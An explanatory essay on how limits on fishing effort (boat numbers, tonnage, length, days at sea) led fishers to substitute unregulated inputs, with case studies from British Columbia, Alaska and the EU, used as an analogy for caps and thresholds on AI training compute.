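# Limits on fishing effort as a guide to limits on AI compute

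## Why limits on inputs invite substitution

For decades, governments tried to protect fish stocks by limiting how many boats could work, how large they could be, and how many days they could spend at sea. Fishers often responded by adding things the rules didn't limit, such as stronger engines or better electronics for finding fish. Lawmakers and researchers have since taken up a similar idea for artificial intelligence, limiting computing power, so the fishing record may be a guide to what such limits would do. In several fisheries, the total catch stayed where the regulator wanted it but the cost of taking it rose, while in a few, the limits on fishing activity worked well.

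### Too many boats

The economic theory behind these limits goes back to Howard Scott Gordon, a Canadian economist who surveyed the fishing industry of Prince Edward Island in the summer of 1951. *Building Integrated Models in Environmental and Natural Resource Economics* (Parent, Mouysset and colleagues, 2024) traces how that fieldwork led to his theory. Gordon found that the numbers of fishermen and traps on the island had grown for years while landings, especially of lobster, stayed flat. In *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, Gordon (1954) attributed most of what people called depletion or overexploitation to the single fact that "the natural resources of the sea yield no economic rent". Rent here means the income left after all costs, including what the fishers' labour and money could have earned elsewhere.

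The rent vanishes because people decide whether to join a fishery by looking at what a typical boat brings home, which is roughly what a new boat will bring home too. But other boats would have caught some of the newcomer's fish anyway, so the new boat adds less to the total catch than it lands. Waters (1991), in *Restricted Access vs. Open Access Methods of Management*, separated two losses that the newcomer imposes on everyone else but does not bear: lower catch rates this season, because more boats share the same fish, and lower catch rates in later seasons, because fewer fish survive to breed. Waters noted that in Monroe County, Florida, the number of spiny lobster traps had tripled since the early 1970s while the harvest fluctuated without any trend.

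Gordon's 1954 model puts this in four short equations:

P = a − bL

L = cEP

C = qE

R = L − C

P is the fish population, L the catch, C the total cost of fishing and R the fishers' profit, with fish priced at 1. E is fishing effort, the activity that fishers apply to the stock, which regulators usually count in boats, days, or engine power multiplied by days. The constant a is the population without any fishing, b is the amount by which each unit of catch reduces the population, c is a technical coefficient and q is the cost of a unit of effort. Combining the first two equations gives L = caE / (1 + cbE), so the catch rises more and more slowly as effort grows.

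As an invented example, let a be 40, b be 10, c be 0.1 and q be 1. With one unit of effort, the fleet catches 2, spends 1 and makes a profit of 1, which is the most it can make at any level of effort. But because a unit of effort brings in 2 and costs 1, more boats enter until effort reaches 3, where the fleet catches 3 and spends 3. Effort has tripled, the catch has risen by half, the profit is gone, and the stock has dropped from half of its unfished level to a quarter. The third unit of effort added only a third of a unit of fish, at a cost of 1. In Gordon's terms, boats enter until the average return equals the cost, but the fleet's profit is largest when the marginal return equals the cost.

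The model is useful for reasoning but poor for forecasting. Parent and colleagues recount that Gordon himself conceded it was not yet practical, because nobody had estimates of the constants, and that the biologist Milner Schaefer criticised him in 1957 for leaving out how fish populations grow. In Gordon's equations, more effort never reduces the sustained catch, but with Schaefer's growth equation it eventually does. The point about entry holds in both versions.

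### What a limit on effort leaves free

Dupont (1989), in *Rent Dissipation in Restricted Access Fisheries*, observed that North American governments adopted quantitative limits on vessels and equipment to curb excessive fishing effort, as Gordon's model suggested, but did not anticipate how fishers would continue to dissipate the rent.

The gap is visible in Gordon's second equation, which fisheries scientists know as the catch equation:

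catch = catchability × effort × stock

Catchability, which corresponds to c in Gordon's notation, is the share of the stock that one unit of effort catches. It depends on the boat, the gear, the electronics and the skill of the crew. A rule that fixes the number of boats or days fixes nominal effort, the quantity an inspector can count, but doesn't limit catchability. The equation contains effort and catchability only as a product, so raising either by the same proportion has the same effect on the stock. In the example above, if c doubles to 0.2 while the inspector still counts one unit of effort, the catch rises from 2 to about 2.67 and the stock falls from 20 to about 13.3, exactly as if the fleet had doubled.

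Waters made the same point in words, arguing that a limit on effort is meant to fix fishing mortality, the proportion of the stock that fishing kills, but that the two are seldom equivalent in practice. If a rule restricts the number of lobster traps per boat, fishers might leave each trap down for a shorter time, buy faster machinery for hauling traps, redesign the traps or try different bait. They might also invent a technique that the rule's drafters did not foresee. Most licensing schemes restrict more than the number of boats, such as their tonnage, but Waters thought it impossible to control every component of effort, even where the technology looks inflexible.

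Economists call this response capital stuffing: adding unrestricted equipment to a restricted unit, such as a wider hull and a stronger engine on a boat of fixed length. The term's origin is uncertain, but it was in use by the mid-1980s, when Townsend (1985) discussed the practice in *On "Capital-Stuffing" in Regulated Fisheries*. Capital stuffing also occurs when governments pay owners to scrap boats. *Commercial Fishing*, a US Congressional Research Service overview of aid and fleet-reduction programmes, counts upgrades to the remaining vessels as capital stuffing and says programmes have to prevent them. *The Problem of Overcapacity*, a 2002 analysis of these buybacks, attributes their mixed record to capital stuffing, since the boats that keep their licences tend to gain fishing power over time.

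All the rules so far are input controls, which limit what producers use. An output control limits what producers take or make. In fishing, the usual output control is a total allowable catch, the amount of fish that a whole fishery may take in a season. Some countries divide it into individual transferable quotas, which are tradable shares held by individual fishers or firms.

Capital stuffing can occur under catch limits as well as input controls. Waters explained that under a total allowable catch with no individual shares, each fisher wants to land as much as possible before the season closes, and so buys a bigger boat or new gear. The catch stays within the total if the regulator closes the season in time, but fishers still spend money racing each other. They do this because they are competing for a common pool, and either kind of rule can leave that competition in place. Individual quotas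 remove much of the reason for capital stuffing, provided that somebody checks what comes ashore, at many ports and for species that are easy to misreport.

Input controls also have an advantage. If a limit on boats held fishing mortality constant, catches would automatically rise when fish were plentiful and fall when they were scarce, and managers would not need to predict the size of the stock. A total allowable catch needs a new estimate whenever the stock changes. The case for limiting boats was therefore sensible, but it depends on how much fishers can raise their catch by using more of the inputs that are not limited.

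### A worked example

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another in producing the same output. When it is zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like one driver to one lorry. A higher elasticity means that one input can replace the other more easily.

Suppose that output depends on two equally weighted inputs, a regulated one, x, and a free one, z, through the standard constant-elasticity production function:

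output = (½xʳ + ½zʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/elasticity

(At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of x times z.) Both inputs start at 1, so output is 1. The regulator then halves x. How much z does the producer need to get output back to 1?

With an elasticity of 2, r is ½, and the producer needs ½√0.5 + ½√z to equal 1, so √z is 1.293 and z is about 1.67. With an elasticity of 1, 0.5z has to equal 1, so z must be 2. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the condition becomes 1/0.5 + 1/z = 2. The first term is already 2, so 1/z would have to be zero. No amount of the free input is enough, because output approaches 1 as z grows but never reaches it.

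A deeper cut pulls the cases further apart:

| Elasticity of substitution | Free input needed when x falls to 0.5 | Free input needed when x falls to 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | No amount is enough | No amount is enough; output stays below 0.5 |

At an elasticity of 2, the producer could maintain its output even under a complete ban on the regulated input by using 4 units of the unregulated one, but at 0.5 a strict enough limit can push output as low as the regulator likes.

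In the same example, substitution also wastes money. If both inputs cost 1 per unit, the producer spent 2 before the rule. After the rule halves one input, the same output costs about 2.17 (9 per cent more) at an elasticity of 2, and 2.5 (25 per cent more) at an elasticity of 1. A limit can therefore make production more expensive without reducing output. The producer will restore output only if the sale price covers the extra cost, so a limit can reduce output somewhat even where full substitution is technically possible.

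So whether a limit on one input holds output down depends on how easily other inputs can replace it, which has to be measured and can't be inferred from the form of the rule. Dupont found only limited substitution in British Columbia's salmon fishery, and noted that much of the earlier literature had simply assumed fixed proportions between inputs, which rules out substitution from the start. Deacon, Finnoff and Tschirhart (2011) showed that the amount of fishing profit a limit on inputs can rescue also depends on how easily fishers can replace the restricted input with unrestricted ones.

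The production function leaves out something large, because it holds technology fixed. A fisher who fits a bigger engine is substituting one existing input for another. But boats, gear and electronics also improve over time, and would do so even if no rule gave fishers a reason to upgrade. Fisheries scientists call the resulting gradual rise in catchability technological creep, and its pace varies between fisheries. A low elasticity offers no lasting protection against it, because better technology yields more from the same permitted inputs. A regulator who wants to hold output steady therefore has to keep tightening the limit.

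### Compute as a regulated input

In AI policy, the input is compute, the computing work that developers use to train or run AI systems. (The word can also mean the hardware itself.) The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total for a training run to the distance a car has travelled, and operations per second, which measure how fast a chip works, to the car's speed. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and a typical figure in legal debates is 10²⁶ FLOP.

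Two kinds of rule use this number. A compute threshold is an amount of compute above which legal duties begin. A developer who crosses it may have to report the training run or test the model for dangerous abilities, as some laws already require, but can then carry on. A compute cap is a maximum that nobody may exceed. Pistillo and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

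By inference from the fishing theory, a cap on compute should give developers a much stronger incentive to find substitutes than a threshold does. A threshold leaves compute as available as before but adds a cost to crossing it, so a developer who stays under it gains only what the duties would have cost. Under a cap, a developer who finds a substitute for compute gains everything that further training would have been worth. This makes a cap far more like a limit on boats than a threshold is.

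Regulators are drawn to compute because they can estimate it before training and check it afterwards, and because only a few firms make the advanced chips that large training runs need. Fishing regulators were drawn to boats for a similar reason, since boats are easy to see and license. The fishing record gives reason to doubt that limiting an input that is easy to count also controls the result. No published work seems to develop this parallel at length, so it has to rest on separate evidence from each field.

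On this reading, the nearest counterpart to catchability is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as better methods let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute. Pistillo and colleagues warn that such improvements could sharply reduce the compute needed to train an advanced model, and they want any threshold to include a mechanism for updating it. For a threshold, this is mostly a maintenance problem, since an outdated one lets some capable models through without a closer look. A cap set at a fixed number of FLOP would have the inspector's problem from the fishing example, because developers could stay at the legal maximum while their models kept getting more capable.

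## Limits on boat numbers and boat size: salmon in British Columbia and Alaska

According to *A History of Pacific Fisheries Policy* (Swenerton, 1993), British Columbia's salmon fishery was the first major fishery in the world to adopt limited entry as a deliberate policy. Limited entry fixes the number of fishing licences or boats. Officials had tried cruder versions before. In 1889 the federal government capped boat licences on the Fraser River at 500 and gave 350 of them to the canneries in proportion to their canning capacity. Canneries expanded to get more licences, and investors built new ones. The number of canneries rose from 12 to 18 within three years, according to *Turning the Tide* (Pearse, 1982), the report of a federal commission of inquiry. The government abandoned the limit in 1892, and a year later the river had more than a thousand licensed boats.

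Three kinds of boat took most of the salmon. Gillnetters hang a wall of netting in which fish tangle, trollers tow lines with hooks, and seiners encircle a school with a large net. Seiners are by far the most powerful. For boats that fished only for salmon in 1980, Pearse put average gross earnings at about $85,000 for a seiner and under $13,000 for a gillnetter. A licence that let its owner choose between the two therefore limited fishing effort only loosely from the start.

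### The Davis Plan

Jack Davis, the Canadian fisheries minister, announced the modern scheme in September 1968, and it took effect the next season. He wanted to raise fishers' incomes and make the salmon runs easier to manage. Any boat that had landed at least 10,000 pounds of pink or chum salmon in 1967 or 1968, or the equivalent in other salmon, qualified for an A licence, which its owner could transfer to a replacement boat. Boats with smaller landings got B licences, which owners could not transfer and the government meant to phase out. *Fleet Reduction in British Columbia's Commercial Salmon Fisheries* (Muse, 1999) reports 5,870 A licences and 1,062 B licences in the first year.

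The freeze let in boats that mainly caught other species. Their owners objected that they had always been free to switch to salmon in a good year, and Davis agreed to count landings of any fish. This added about 160 boats, 60 of them from the halibut fleet. The plan was meant to stop expansion, but Pearse concluded that the government had licensed more fishing capacity than had ever worked the salmon runs.

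Because the rule limited the number of boats but not their size, owners bought bigger ones. *Limited Entry in the Salmon Fishery* (Campbell, 1972), written by a fisheries official who had worked on licence control for 20 years, records that in 1969 owners replaced 76 boats totalling 187 tons with 76 boats totalling 596 tons. Tonnage here measures a boat's interior space, not its weight. Swenerton values the old boats at $174,000 and the new ones at $1,773,000. The average boat retired was about 2.5 tons and worth $2,300, and the average replacement was about 7.8 tons and worth $23,300. Some owners paid as little as $500 for a small licensed boat, retired it, and put the licence on a seiner worth up to $70,000.

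Campbell explained that officials had considered a tonnage rule at the outset but decided to watch the first year's boatbuilding and step in if they had to. In 1970 they ruled that a new boat could have no more tonnage than the one it replaced. The price of small boats fell at once, because buying one no longer gave someone the right to build a large one.

Naval architects could also get around the tonnage rule. Pearse pointed out that a boat's official net tonnage includes interior space other than the fish hold, and that surveyors have to use judgement to classify that space, so a designer could enlarge the hold without changing the official figure. About 85 per cent of the salmon fleet was under 15 tons, and the law didn't require a survey for boats that small. The department added a limit on length, so that owners had to replace boats foot for foot as well as ton for ton.

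Owners could still combine licences by retiring several gillnetters and using their total tonnage to license one large seiner, a practice known as pyramiding. This reduced the number of boats, as the government wanted, but the seiner could catch far more than the gillnetters it replaced. The department eventually banned pyramiding. It did not restrict switching between types of gear until 1977, when it put a moratorium on new seiners, and Pearse thought even that was not fully effective. In 1982, according to Muse, the department divided the fleet into boats that could use seines and boats that could not.

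By then owners were investing in features that the limits didn't cover, such as engines, hull design, electronics, and powered machinery for handling nets. Reimer's *Multiple Margins of Fishing Behavior* uses the case as its example of fishers expanding into the "free" dimensions of effort. Pearse thought that if the department restricted every dimension at once, the rules would be virtually impossible to enforce and would rule out any technical improvement in fishing.

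The government also tried to buy boats out of the fishery. Between 1971 and 1974, a committee spent about $6 million on 362 boats, removed their licences, and auctioned them on condition that they never be used for commercial fishing on that coast again. But over roughly the same period, the market price of a licence rose from about $250 per ton to about $7,000, while the licence fees that funded the scheme did not change. Pearse attributed most of the rise to record catches and prices for salmon and herring. The fixed supply of licences must have helped too, since the only way into a profitable fishery was to buy a licence from someone already in it. Campbell described a few owners who sold the committee their boats, which mainly caught other fish, and then built new boats for those fisheries with a government subsidy that covered 35 per cent of the cost.

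The plan appears to have succeeded in reducing the number of boats. According to Pearse's figures, 6,104 boats landed salmon in 1969 and 4,707 in 1980, a fall of 23 per cent. But over the same years, the number of seiners, including those that also fished for herring, rose from 369 to 532.

### More capital, but compared with what?

Pearse estimated that the fleet's capacity, already excessive in 1969, had doubled or perhaps trebled by 1982. Swenerton gives an increase of almost 500 per cent in the real capital value of the boats, but that figure includes the market value of their licences. Much of the increase could come from higher licence prices, so Pearse's estimate is the better guide to the change in fishing power.

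Neither figure measures the effect of the controls, because the fleet was already growing before 1969. In *Impact of Canada's Pacific Salmon Fleet Control Program* (1979), Peter Pearse and James Wilen compared growth before and under the controls, and found that real capital in the fleet grew more slowly under them. They still judged that the programme had failed to stop redundant investment. Both findings can be true because even slow growth wastes money when a fleet already has too many boats.

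The early records also suggest that the licence limit had some effect. In Campbell's tables, owners built 210 new salmon boats in 1968 and 99 in 1971, and total spending on new boats fell from $4.1 million to $2.0 million. The average new boat cost about the same in both years. Owners' estimates of the fleet's total value rose from $95.2 million in 1969 to $100.6 million in 1971, but Campbell attributed the whole increase to higher valuations of existing boats. The large wave of investment came later, when salmon and herring prices rose sharply.

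The herring roe fishery on the same coast hints at what would have happened during that boom if anyone could have bought a boat and fished for salmon. It opened in 1972 to supply a lucrative Japanese market, and many boats soon joined it. When the government restricted it in 1974, officials hoped to issue 150 licences for seiners and 450 for gillnetters. They issued 270 and 1,400, despite charging an unprecedented $2,000 a year for most of the seine licences. Salmon fishing was also profitable in those years, and without the Davis Plan it would probably have attracted a similar influx of boats. Swenerton thought it "highly likely" that capacity grew less than it would have without the plan.

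The government also caused some of the growth, because one part of it was paying for fishing capacity that another part was trying to remove. Swenerton reports that federal assistance to Pacific fishers came to $133 million between 1974 and 1981, twice the total for the previous two decades, and that shipyard subsidies and tax credits for new boats continued. Cheap finance and high prices would have led owners to invest in any case, so their efforts to work around the licence rules were not the only reason for the new capital, though the rules did influence what they bought.

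The extra capacity didn't bring in more fish. Pearse wrote that it "contributes nothing to the catch", and Swenerton likewise found that costs rose and catches did not. Landings rose and fell with the salmon runs, and most of the growth in their value came from higher prices. This fishery therefore doesn't fit the common account in which fishers get around the controls and catch more fish. Separate rules on when, where and with what gear boats could fish protected the salmon, and managers tightened those rules as the fleet's fishing power grew. The licence limit never had to hold the catch down by itself. It was meant to stop fishers from spending so much to take the same fish, and it worked badly.

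The waste could also harm the fish, because a powerful fleet leaves managers little room for error. The herring roe fishery was the extreme case. Its licences went to people, who could switch to a larger boat every year, so fishing power was even less restrained than in the salmon fleet. Managers sometimes opened the fishery for only a few minutes. Pearse found that the fleet often exceeded its catch targets, and that at other times officers didn't dare open the fishery at all.

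Pearse recommended individual quotas for most other commercial species, including halibut, which later got them. He thought quotas unworkable for salmon and roe herring, because the size of the runs varies so widely and unpredictably that nobody could promise each boat a tonnage in advance. Canada therefore continued to rely on licences for salmon, and had to pay to buy them back. Muse describes a 1996 programme in which the government spent close to C$80 million to retire 797 licences, paying an average of about C$414,000 for each seine licence. It also restricted every remaining licence to one type of gear and one part of the coast, closing two gaps that had been open since 1969. Muse warned that the remaining boats were still competing for the same fish and might spend the gains on upgrades.

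### Dupont's test for substitution

This evidence shows that owners expanded other inputs, but not how well those inputs made up for a smaller boat. Diane Dupont, a Canadian economist, set out to measure this, and she began by objecting to the usual method. Economists normally estimate how easily one input replaces another from how businesses respond to prices, such as whether owners buy more gear when boats become more expensive. That calculation assumes that owners can freely choose the amount of every input. An owner at a legal limit on tonnage can't, and the regulator is changing a quantity rather than a price.

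In Dupont (1990), in *Input Controls in a Fishery*, a working paper, each owner instead takes tonnage, permitted fishing days and the abundance of fish as given. The owner then chooses labour, fuel, gear and output to make the most profit at current prices. From this model Dupont estimated what economists call the elasticity of intensity:

elasticity of intensity = percentage change in the free input ÷ percentage change in the restricted input

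A negative elasticity means that the two inputs are substitutes. If the elasticity between gear and tonnage is −0.5, a 10 per cent cut in permitted tonnage leads the owner to use 5 per cent more gear. A positive elasticity means that the inputs are complements, so an owner with a smaller boat also uses less gear.

Dupont also showed that the usual measure, the ordinary cross-price elasticity, can badly misstate the response to a legal limit. It equals the elasticity of intensity multiplied by the restricted input's own-price elasticity, which measures how strongly owners cut back on that input when its price rises. It therefore overstates the response when owners cut back a great deal and understates it when they hardly cut back. Dupont illustrated this with Dale Squires's estimates for New England trawlers, which faced no such limits. Squires found an elasticity of 2.125 between capital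 and fuel, and an own-price elasticity of −2.821 for capital. Dividing the first by the second gives an elasticity of intensity of about −0.75. A regulator who took 2.125 as the likely response to a limit on capital would have overestimated its size nearly threefold.

The data came from a random survey of British Columbia fishers for 1982, matched with records of their catches and revenue. Dupont kept only the boats dedicated to salmon, which left 21 seiners, 84 trollers, 80 gillnetters and 60 boats that used both gillnets and trolling lines. The working paper gives full results for two of the four groups:

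| Response to permitted tonnage (standard error) | Seiners | Gillnet-trollers |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | −0.010 (0.029) | 0.452 (0.170) |
| Fuel | 0.336 (0.180) | 0.571 (0.356) |
| Gear | −0.425 (0.251) | 1.608 (1.253) |

On these figures, a seine owner who lost 10 per cent of permitted tonnage would use about 4 per cent more gear. A gillnet-troller owner would use less of everything after the same cut, although the estimate for gear is too imprecise to rely on. Dupont reported that trollers resembled seiners and that gillnetters resembled gillnet-trollers. *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery* (Dupont 1991), the published article, also reports evidence of substitution for two vessel types.

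The tonnage limit therefore seems to have worked on two of the four vessel types, gillnetters and gillnet-trollers, which together landed 38 per cent of the fish. The other two types, whose owners could substitute other inputs for tonnage, landed the rest. One of these, the seiners, made up only 8 per cent of the fleet but landed 38 per cent of the fish. Dupont concluded that the programme had not prevented fishers from dissipating the rent on a large scale, and urged regulators to consider individual quotas or taxes on the catch instead.

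The estimates are weaker than that conclusion suggests. Dupont classed labour as a substitute for tonnage on seiners, but the estimate of −0.010 is indistinguishable from zero. The result for gear comes from 21 boats and is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Even if it is right, owners would respond to a 10 per cent cut in tonnage by increasing gear by only 4 per cent. But the model covers only the short run, in which an owner adjusts crew, fuel and gear on an existing boat. It leaves out owners who combine three gillnet licences into a seiner, or who commission a hull with a bigger hold for the same official tonnage. The largest changes in the fleet were of that kind, so her figures probably understate what owners could do over a decade.

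### Alaska's length limits

Alaska closed some of these gaps when it limited entry to its own salmon fisheries. Muse notes that an Alaskan permit belongs to a person and covers one area and one type of gear, so a gillnetter can't turn it into a licence for a seiner. But Alaska has long limited boat size by length alone.

Salmon seiners in Southeast Alaska may not be longer than 58 feet. *The 58 foot law did not limit fleet capacity*, a submission from an interested party that wanted the limit repealed, gives average tonnages by the decade in which the boats were built. Boats built before the 1960s averaged about 45 tons, and those built in the 2000s averaged 125. The submission also estimates the tonnage of individual boats by multiplying length, width and depth by 0.0067. A 58-foot boat from before 1940, 14.5 feet wide and 6.4 feet deep, comes to 36 tons. A 58-foot boat built in 2008, 25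 feet wide and 12.5 feet deep, comes to 121 tons, more than a 73-foot boat from 1989. The submission quotes an unnamed man in a fishing publication describing a newly built boat: "We built an 85-footer that's only 58 feet long." By inference, designing a computer chip to fit just inside a legal limit is the same kind of response.

The 58-foot length limit made fishing capacity more expensive but did not cap it. A short, wide hull pushes more water aside than a long, slim one and burns more fuel at the same speed. Alaska's Board of Fisheries, which writes the state's fishing rules, later let seiners carry a bulbous bow that extends past 58 feet to recover some of the lost efficiency.

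Because the source has an interest in repeal, its conclusion that the limit serves no purpose deserves more caution than its measurements, which anybody could check against vessel records. Tonnage is also a poor proxy for the salmon catch. The submission argues that a seiner's success depends on handling the net well, not on the size of the boat. It also says that about half of the Southeast seine fleet works in other fisheries too, and larger boats have an advantage in several of those, so some of the extra tonnage was presumably for them.

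In Bristol Bay, in southwest Alaska, salmon gillnet boats have been limited to 32 feet since 1949. *Bristol Bay Vessel Characteristics*, from the Bristol Bay Economic Development Corporation, compares the boats in the 2025 fleet by where their owners live. The corporation works for communities in the region and wants to keep the limit. Boats belonging to Alaskans from outside the bay are commonly one and a half to two times as large as local boats on several measures, including horsepower. Boats from outside Alaska often have at least double the horsepower and storage of local ones. Local boats tend to be a little shorter, but because no boat can exceed 32 feet, length can't explain much of a twofold difference in storage, and the rest must come from width and depth.

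Owners have also stretched the definition of length. The 32-foot limit excludes certain attachments, such as the roller that guides the net aboard, the basket that catches fish falling out of it, and the guard around the propulsion unit, provided they don't help the boat float or skim over the water. BBEDC's *One-Page Issue Summary* reports that the Alaska Wildlife Troopers, who enforce the rule, have found some baskets and guards made of sealed aluminium tubes, which float, and some net rollers mounted on structures that extend the working deck past the stern. *Proposal 85*, a suggested rule change that the Alaska Department of Fish and Game published for the Board's 2025–26 meetings, adds that some hulls continue for up to five feet beneath the propulsion unit. Troopers measuring a boat therefore have to judge what each attachment is for. They wrote to every permit holder about the problem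 in February 2023.

Fishers have proposed conflicting changes to the 32-foot limit. Abe Williams asked the Board to raise it to 36 feet. He argued that processors pay more for fish that arrive in refrigerated seawater, and that a 32-foot boat is less stable when its hold is full of both fish and water. Matt Marinkovich proposed a limit of 34 feet 2 inches, with nearly every attachment counted. The additional 26 inches match the existing allowances for an anchor roller (8 inches) and trim tabs (18 inches), which are small extensions at the bottom of the stern, so his proposal would mostly replace a list of exemptions with one number that a trooper can check. Robert Heyano would keep the limit at 32 feet and allow a fixed 18 inches behind the boat for attachments that add no flotation, planing surface or storage.

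BBEDC opposes any increase in the 32-foot limit and wants the troopers to be able to enforce it. It submitted a legal memorandum arguing that the limit applies all year to any boat registered for the Bristol Bay salmon fishery, so troopers could measure boats in the shipyard before the season starts. BBEDC's main concern is local access to the fishery. If the limit rose, the owners best able to pay for a longer boat would be those who already have the most powerful boats, and most of them live outside the region. People in the villages around the bay would have to borrow to keep up or accept a smaller share of the fish. The present inequality arose under the 32-foot rule, which weakens BBEDC's case but doesn't defeat it, because a boat is harder to enlarge when owners can add only width and depth.

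## Limits on fishing days and the yearly growth of catching power

A boat of fixed length can still spend more days at sea, so some governments have limited fishing time as well as boats. The European Union did so for more than a decade to protect its cod. But a limit on days doesn't fix the amount of fishing, because fishers can choose which days to use and better equipment lets them catch more on each one.

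### From days to kilowatt-days

By the early 2000s, cod had fallen to dangerously low numbers in the North Sea, the Irish Sea, the waters west of Scotland, and the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. The EU's first recovery plan, adopted in 2004, combined catch quotas with a schedule of cuts in days at sea. The plan sorted boats into 39 categories by gear, according to *Lessons for fisheries management from the EU cod recovery plan* (Kraak, Bailey and colleagues, 2013). Some categories with finer nets got more days, so a skipper could gain fishing time by switching to a finer net, which lets fewer young fish escape.

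Ministers replaced that plan after four years. In the Council of the European Union's *Regulation 2008/1342* (2008), they conceded that none of the four stocks showed clear signs of recovery, though the North Sea was improving a little. From January 2009, each country had a yearly budget for each of eight types of gear, counted in kilowatt-days:

effort = engine power in kilowatts × days at sea

A boat with a 500-kilowatt engine uses 5,000 kilowatt-days in ten days, and one with a 1,000-kilowatt engine uses the same amount in five. Counting kilowatt-days dealt with one of the gaps in British Columbia's boat limits, because a stronger engine now used up the budget faster. The unit did not account for nets, electronics or the skipper's skill.

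The plan aimed for a fishing mortality rate of 0.4, which would remove about a third of the cod in a year if nothing else killed them. Outside the North Sea, it required the rate to fall by 10, 15 or 25 per cent a year, depending on how depleted the stock was. (The North Sea had slightly different rules because the EU shares that stock with Norway.) The kilowatt-day budgets for the gears that took most of the cod fell by the same percentage. Countries could get some effort back if their boats avoided catching cod, for instance by using nets that let cod escape.

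### What happened to the cod

In 2011 STECF, the EU's scientific advisory committee on fisheries, and ICES, which assesses fish stocks in the north-east Atlantic, jointly reviewed the results. Kraak and colleagues took part in the review and summarise its findings, which appeared in full in STECF's *Evaluation of multi-annual plans for cod in Irish Sea, Kattegat, North Sea* (2011). Regulated effort fell in all four areas, but fishing mortality mostly did not. The reviewers found no reduction in mortality in the Irish Sea or west of Scotland, and a reduction averaging only 1.5 per cent a year in the North Sea. Mortality probably fell somewhat in the Kattegat, but the data there were too poor for a reliable estimate.

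This failure was due mainly to the quotas, not the limits on effort. The quotas covered the cod that boats landed, not the cod they caught, so a crew that had used up its cod quota could legally go on fishing for haddock and throw the extra cod overboard. West of Scotland, known cod catches in 2009 and 2010 were six to seven times the quota. The effort limits were meant to send boats home before they caught more cod than their quota allowed.

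But the limits were often too loose to do that. Each country's budget started from its effort in 2004–2006 or 2005–2007, and by 2008 most fleets were already fishing less. If a country used 100 units of effort in the earlier period and 80 in 2008, a 25 per cent cut would leave it with 75, only 6 per cent less than it used in 2008. A 15 per cent cut would leave it with 85, so it could fish more than it did in 2008. The EU case is therefore a poor guide to what a tight limit would have done.

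Larger cuts in fishing effort may have helped. Effort had dropped markedly before 2009, as governments paid to scrap boats and the first plan cut fishing days, and fishing mortality in the North Sea also declined after 2000. In the eastern Baltic, cod fishing fell to the target rate, but the cut in effort was not the only reason. Boats there fish for cod alone, much of the Polish fleet stayed in port, enforcement improved, and several strong generations of young cod arrived.

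In 1996 the Faroe Islands, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom outside the EU, replaced their catch quotas for cod, haddock and saithe, introduced two years earlier, with fishing days, which the government divided among groups of boats. Crews could land whatever they caught, so they had no over-quota fish to throw away. But the government still had to set the right number of days. It aimed for the fleet to catch about a third of each stock every year, but ICES estimated that the fleet fished cod harder than this for much of the next two decades.

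### Why days differ

Even a tight limit on days might not cut fishing mortality in proportion, because fishers can give up their lowest-earning days first. Kraak and colleagues report an exercise that took the 2010 logbooks of Irish trawlers and left out the quarter of trips that earned least per unit of effort. This reduced the cod catch of boats targeting cod by only 5 per cent in the Irish Sea and 7 per cent west of Scotland. The reduction was 23 per cent for Irish Sea boats with finer nets, which caught cod while fishing for other species.

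Skippers can't fully predict which trips will be poor, so these figures exaggerate what they could achieve by choosing among trips. Still, the figures suggest that a limit on days controls accidental catches better than deliberate ones. North Sea data from 2003 to 2009 were consistent with this, though Kraak and colleagues wanted further study before anyone relied on the pattern. By inference, an AI developer whose compute shrank would also drop its least promising experiments first, so a small cut might barely slow it.

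Fishers can also catch more per day by choosing better grounds. When a stock shrinks, the remaining fish may gather in the best habitat and stay as dense there as before, so boats that follow them can take a large share of the stock in a few days. Satellite tracking of the main Irish fleets between 2006 and 2010 showed that effort rose steadily in areas with medium or high numbers of cod, the opposite of what the plan intended. Some North Sea fleets earned more per unit of effort between 2006 and 2009, while fishing shifted towards larger and more efficient boats. But cod made up a declining share of these fleets' revenue, so much of the gain may have come from other fish.

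A crew can also fit more fishing into each day by towing a wider net or hauling it faster. Hoyle (2024), in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, a review for tuna managers, points out that a boat which sets its gear more often raises its catch per day but not its catch per set. How fast catchability appears to grow therefore depends partly on whether the regulator counts days or sets. Better electronics can raise the catch by either measure. Hoyle cites a study of Australian prawn trawlers in which satellite navigation alone added 4 per cent to a boat's fishing power. With a plotter, which displays the boat's position on a chart, the gain was 7 per cent in the first year, 9 per cent in the second and 12 per cent in the third, as skippers learned to use it.

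When fishing days are cut, a fleet can skip poor trips to save days for better ones. This is substitution, and it eventually runs out because the fleet has only so many poor trips to drop. Buying sonar because it finds more fish is mostly technological creep, which accumulates every year even if the limit never changes.

The effect of a limit on fishing days is hard to separate from the yearly growth of catching power, because a limit makes each day more valuable and so gives fishers a reason to buy sonar sooner. To measure the limit's effect, researchers would need to compare similar fleets with and without one. Regulators can also suppress improvement, though this has drawbacks. Hoyle cites research on the Dutch herring fisheries, where the law prevented technical change and almost none occurred for more than 300 years.

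### Measuring the growth

Researchers usually estimate technological creep by comparing the catches of boats with and without a piece of equipment and adding up the gains as it spreads through the fleet. But small upgrades and better information rarely appear in the records, so Hoyle thinks most of these estimates are too low. Researchers can instead compare commercial catch rates with scientific surveys of the stock. In principle this captures every source of growth in catching power, but both sets of figures vary so much from year to year that the trend is hard to see.

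In 2014, Ole Eigaard and colleagues reviewed studies of new gear, engines and electronics, and estimated that catchability rises by an average of 3.2 per cent a year, a rate that doubles it in about 22 years. In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly pooled 51 estimates, most of them between 2 and 4 per cent a year. The University of British Columbia, where both work, gave their average as 2 per cent, at which catchability doubles every 35 years.

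Palomares and Pauly also found that longer studies reported slower growth. Hoyle gives the equation they fitted:

annual growth in per cent = 13.8 × (length of study in years)^−0.511

The equation gives the following rates, with the total growth that each would produce over the period:

| Length of study | Growth per year | Catchability at the end, if it starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 6.1% | 1.3 |
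| 10 years | 4.3% | 1.5 |
| 20 years | 3.0% | 1.8 |
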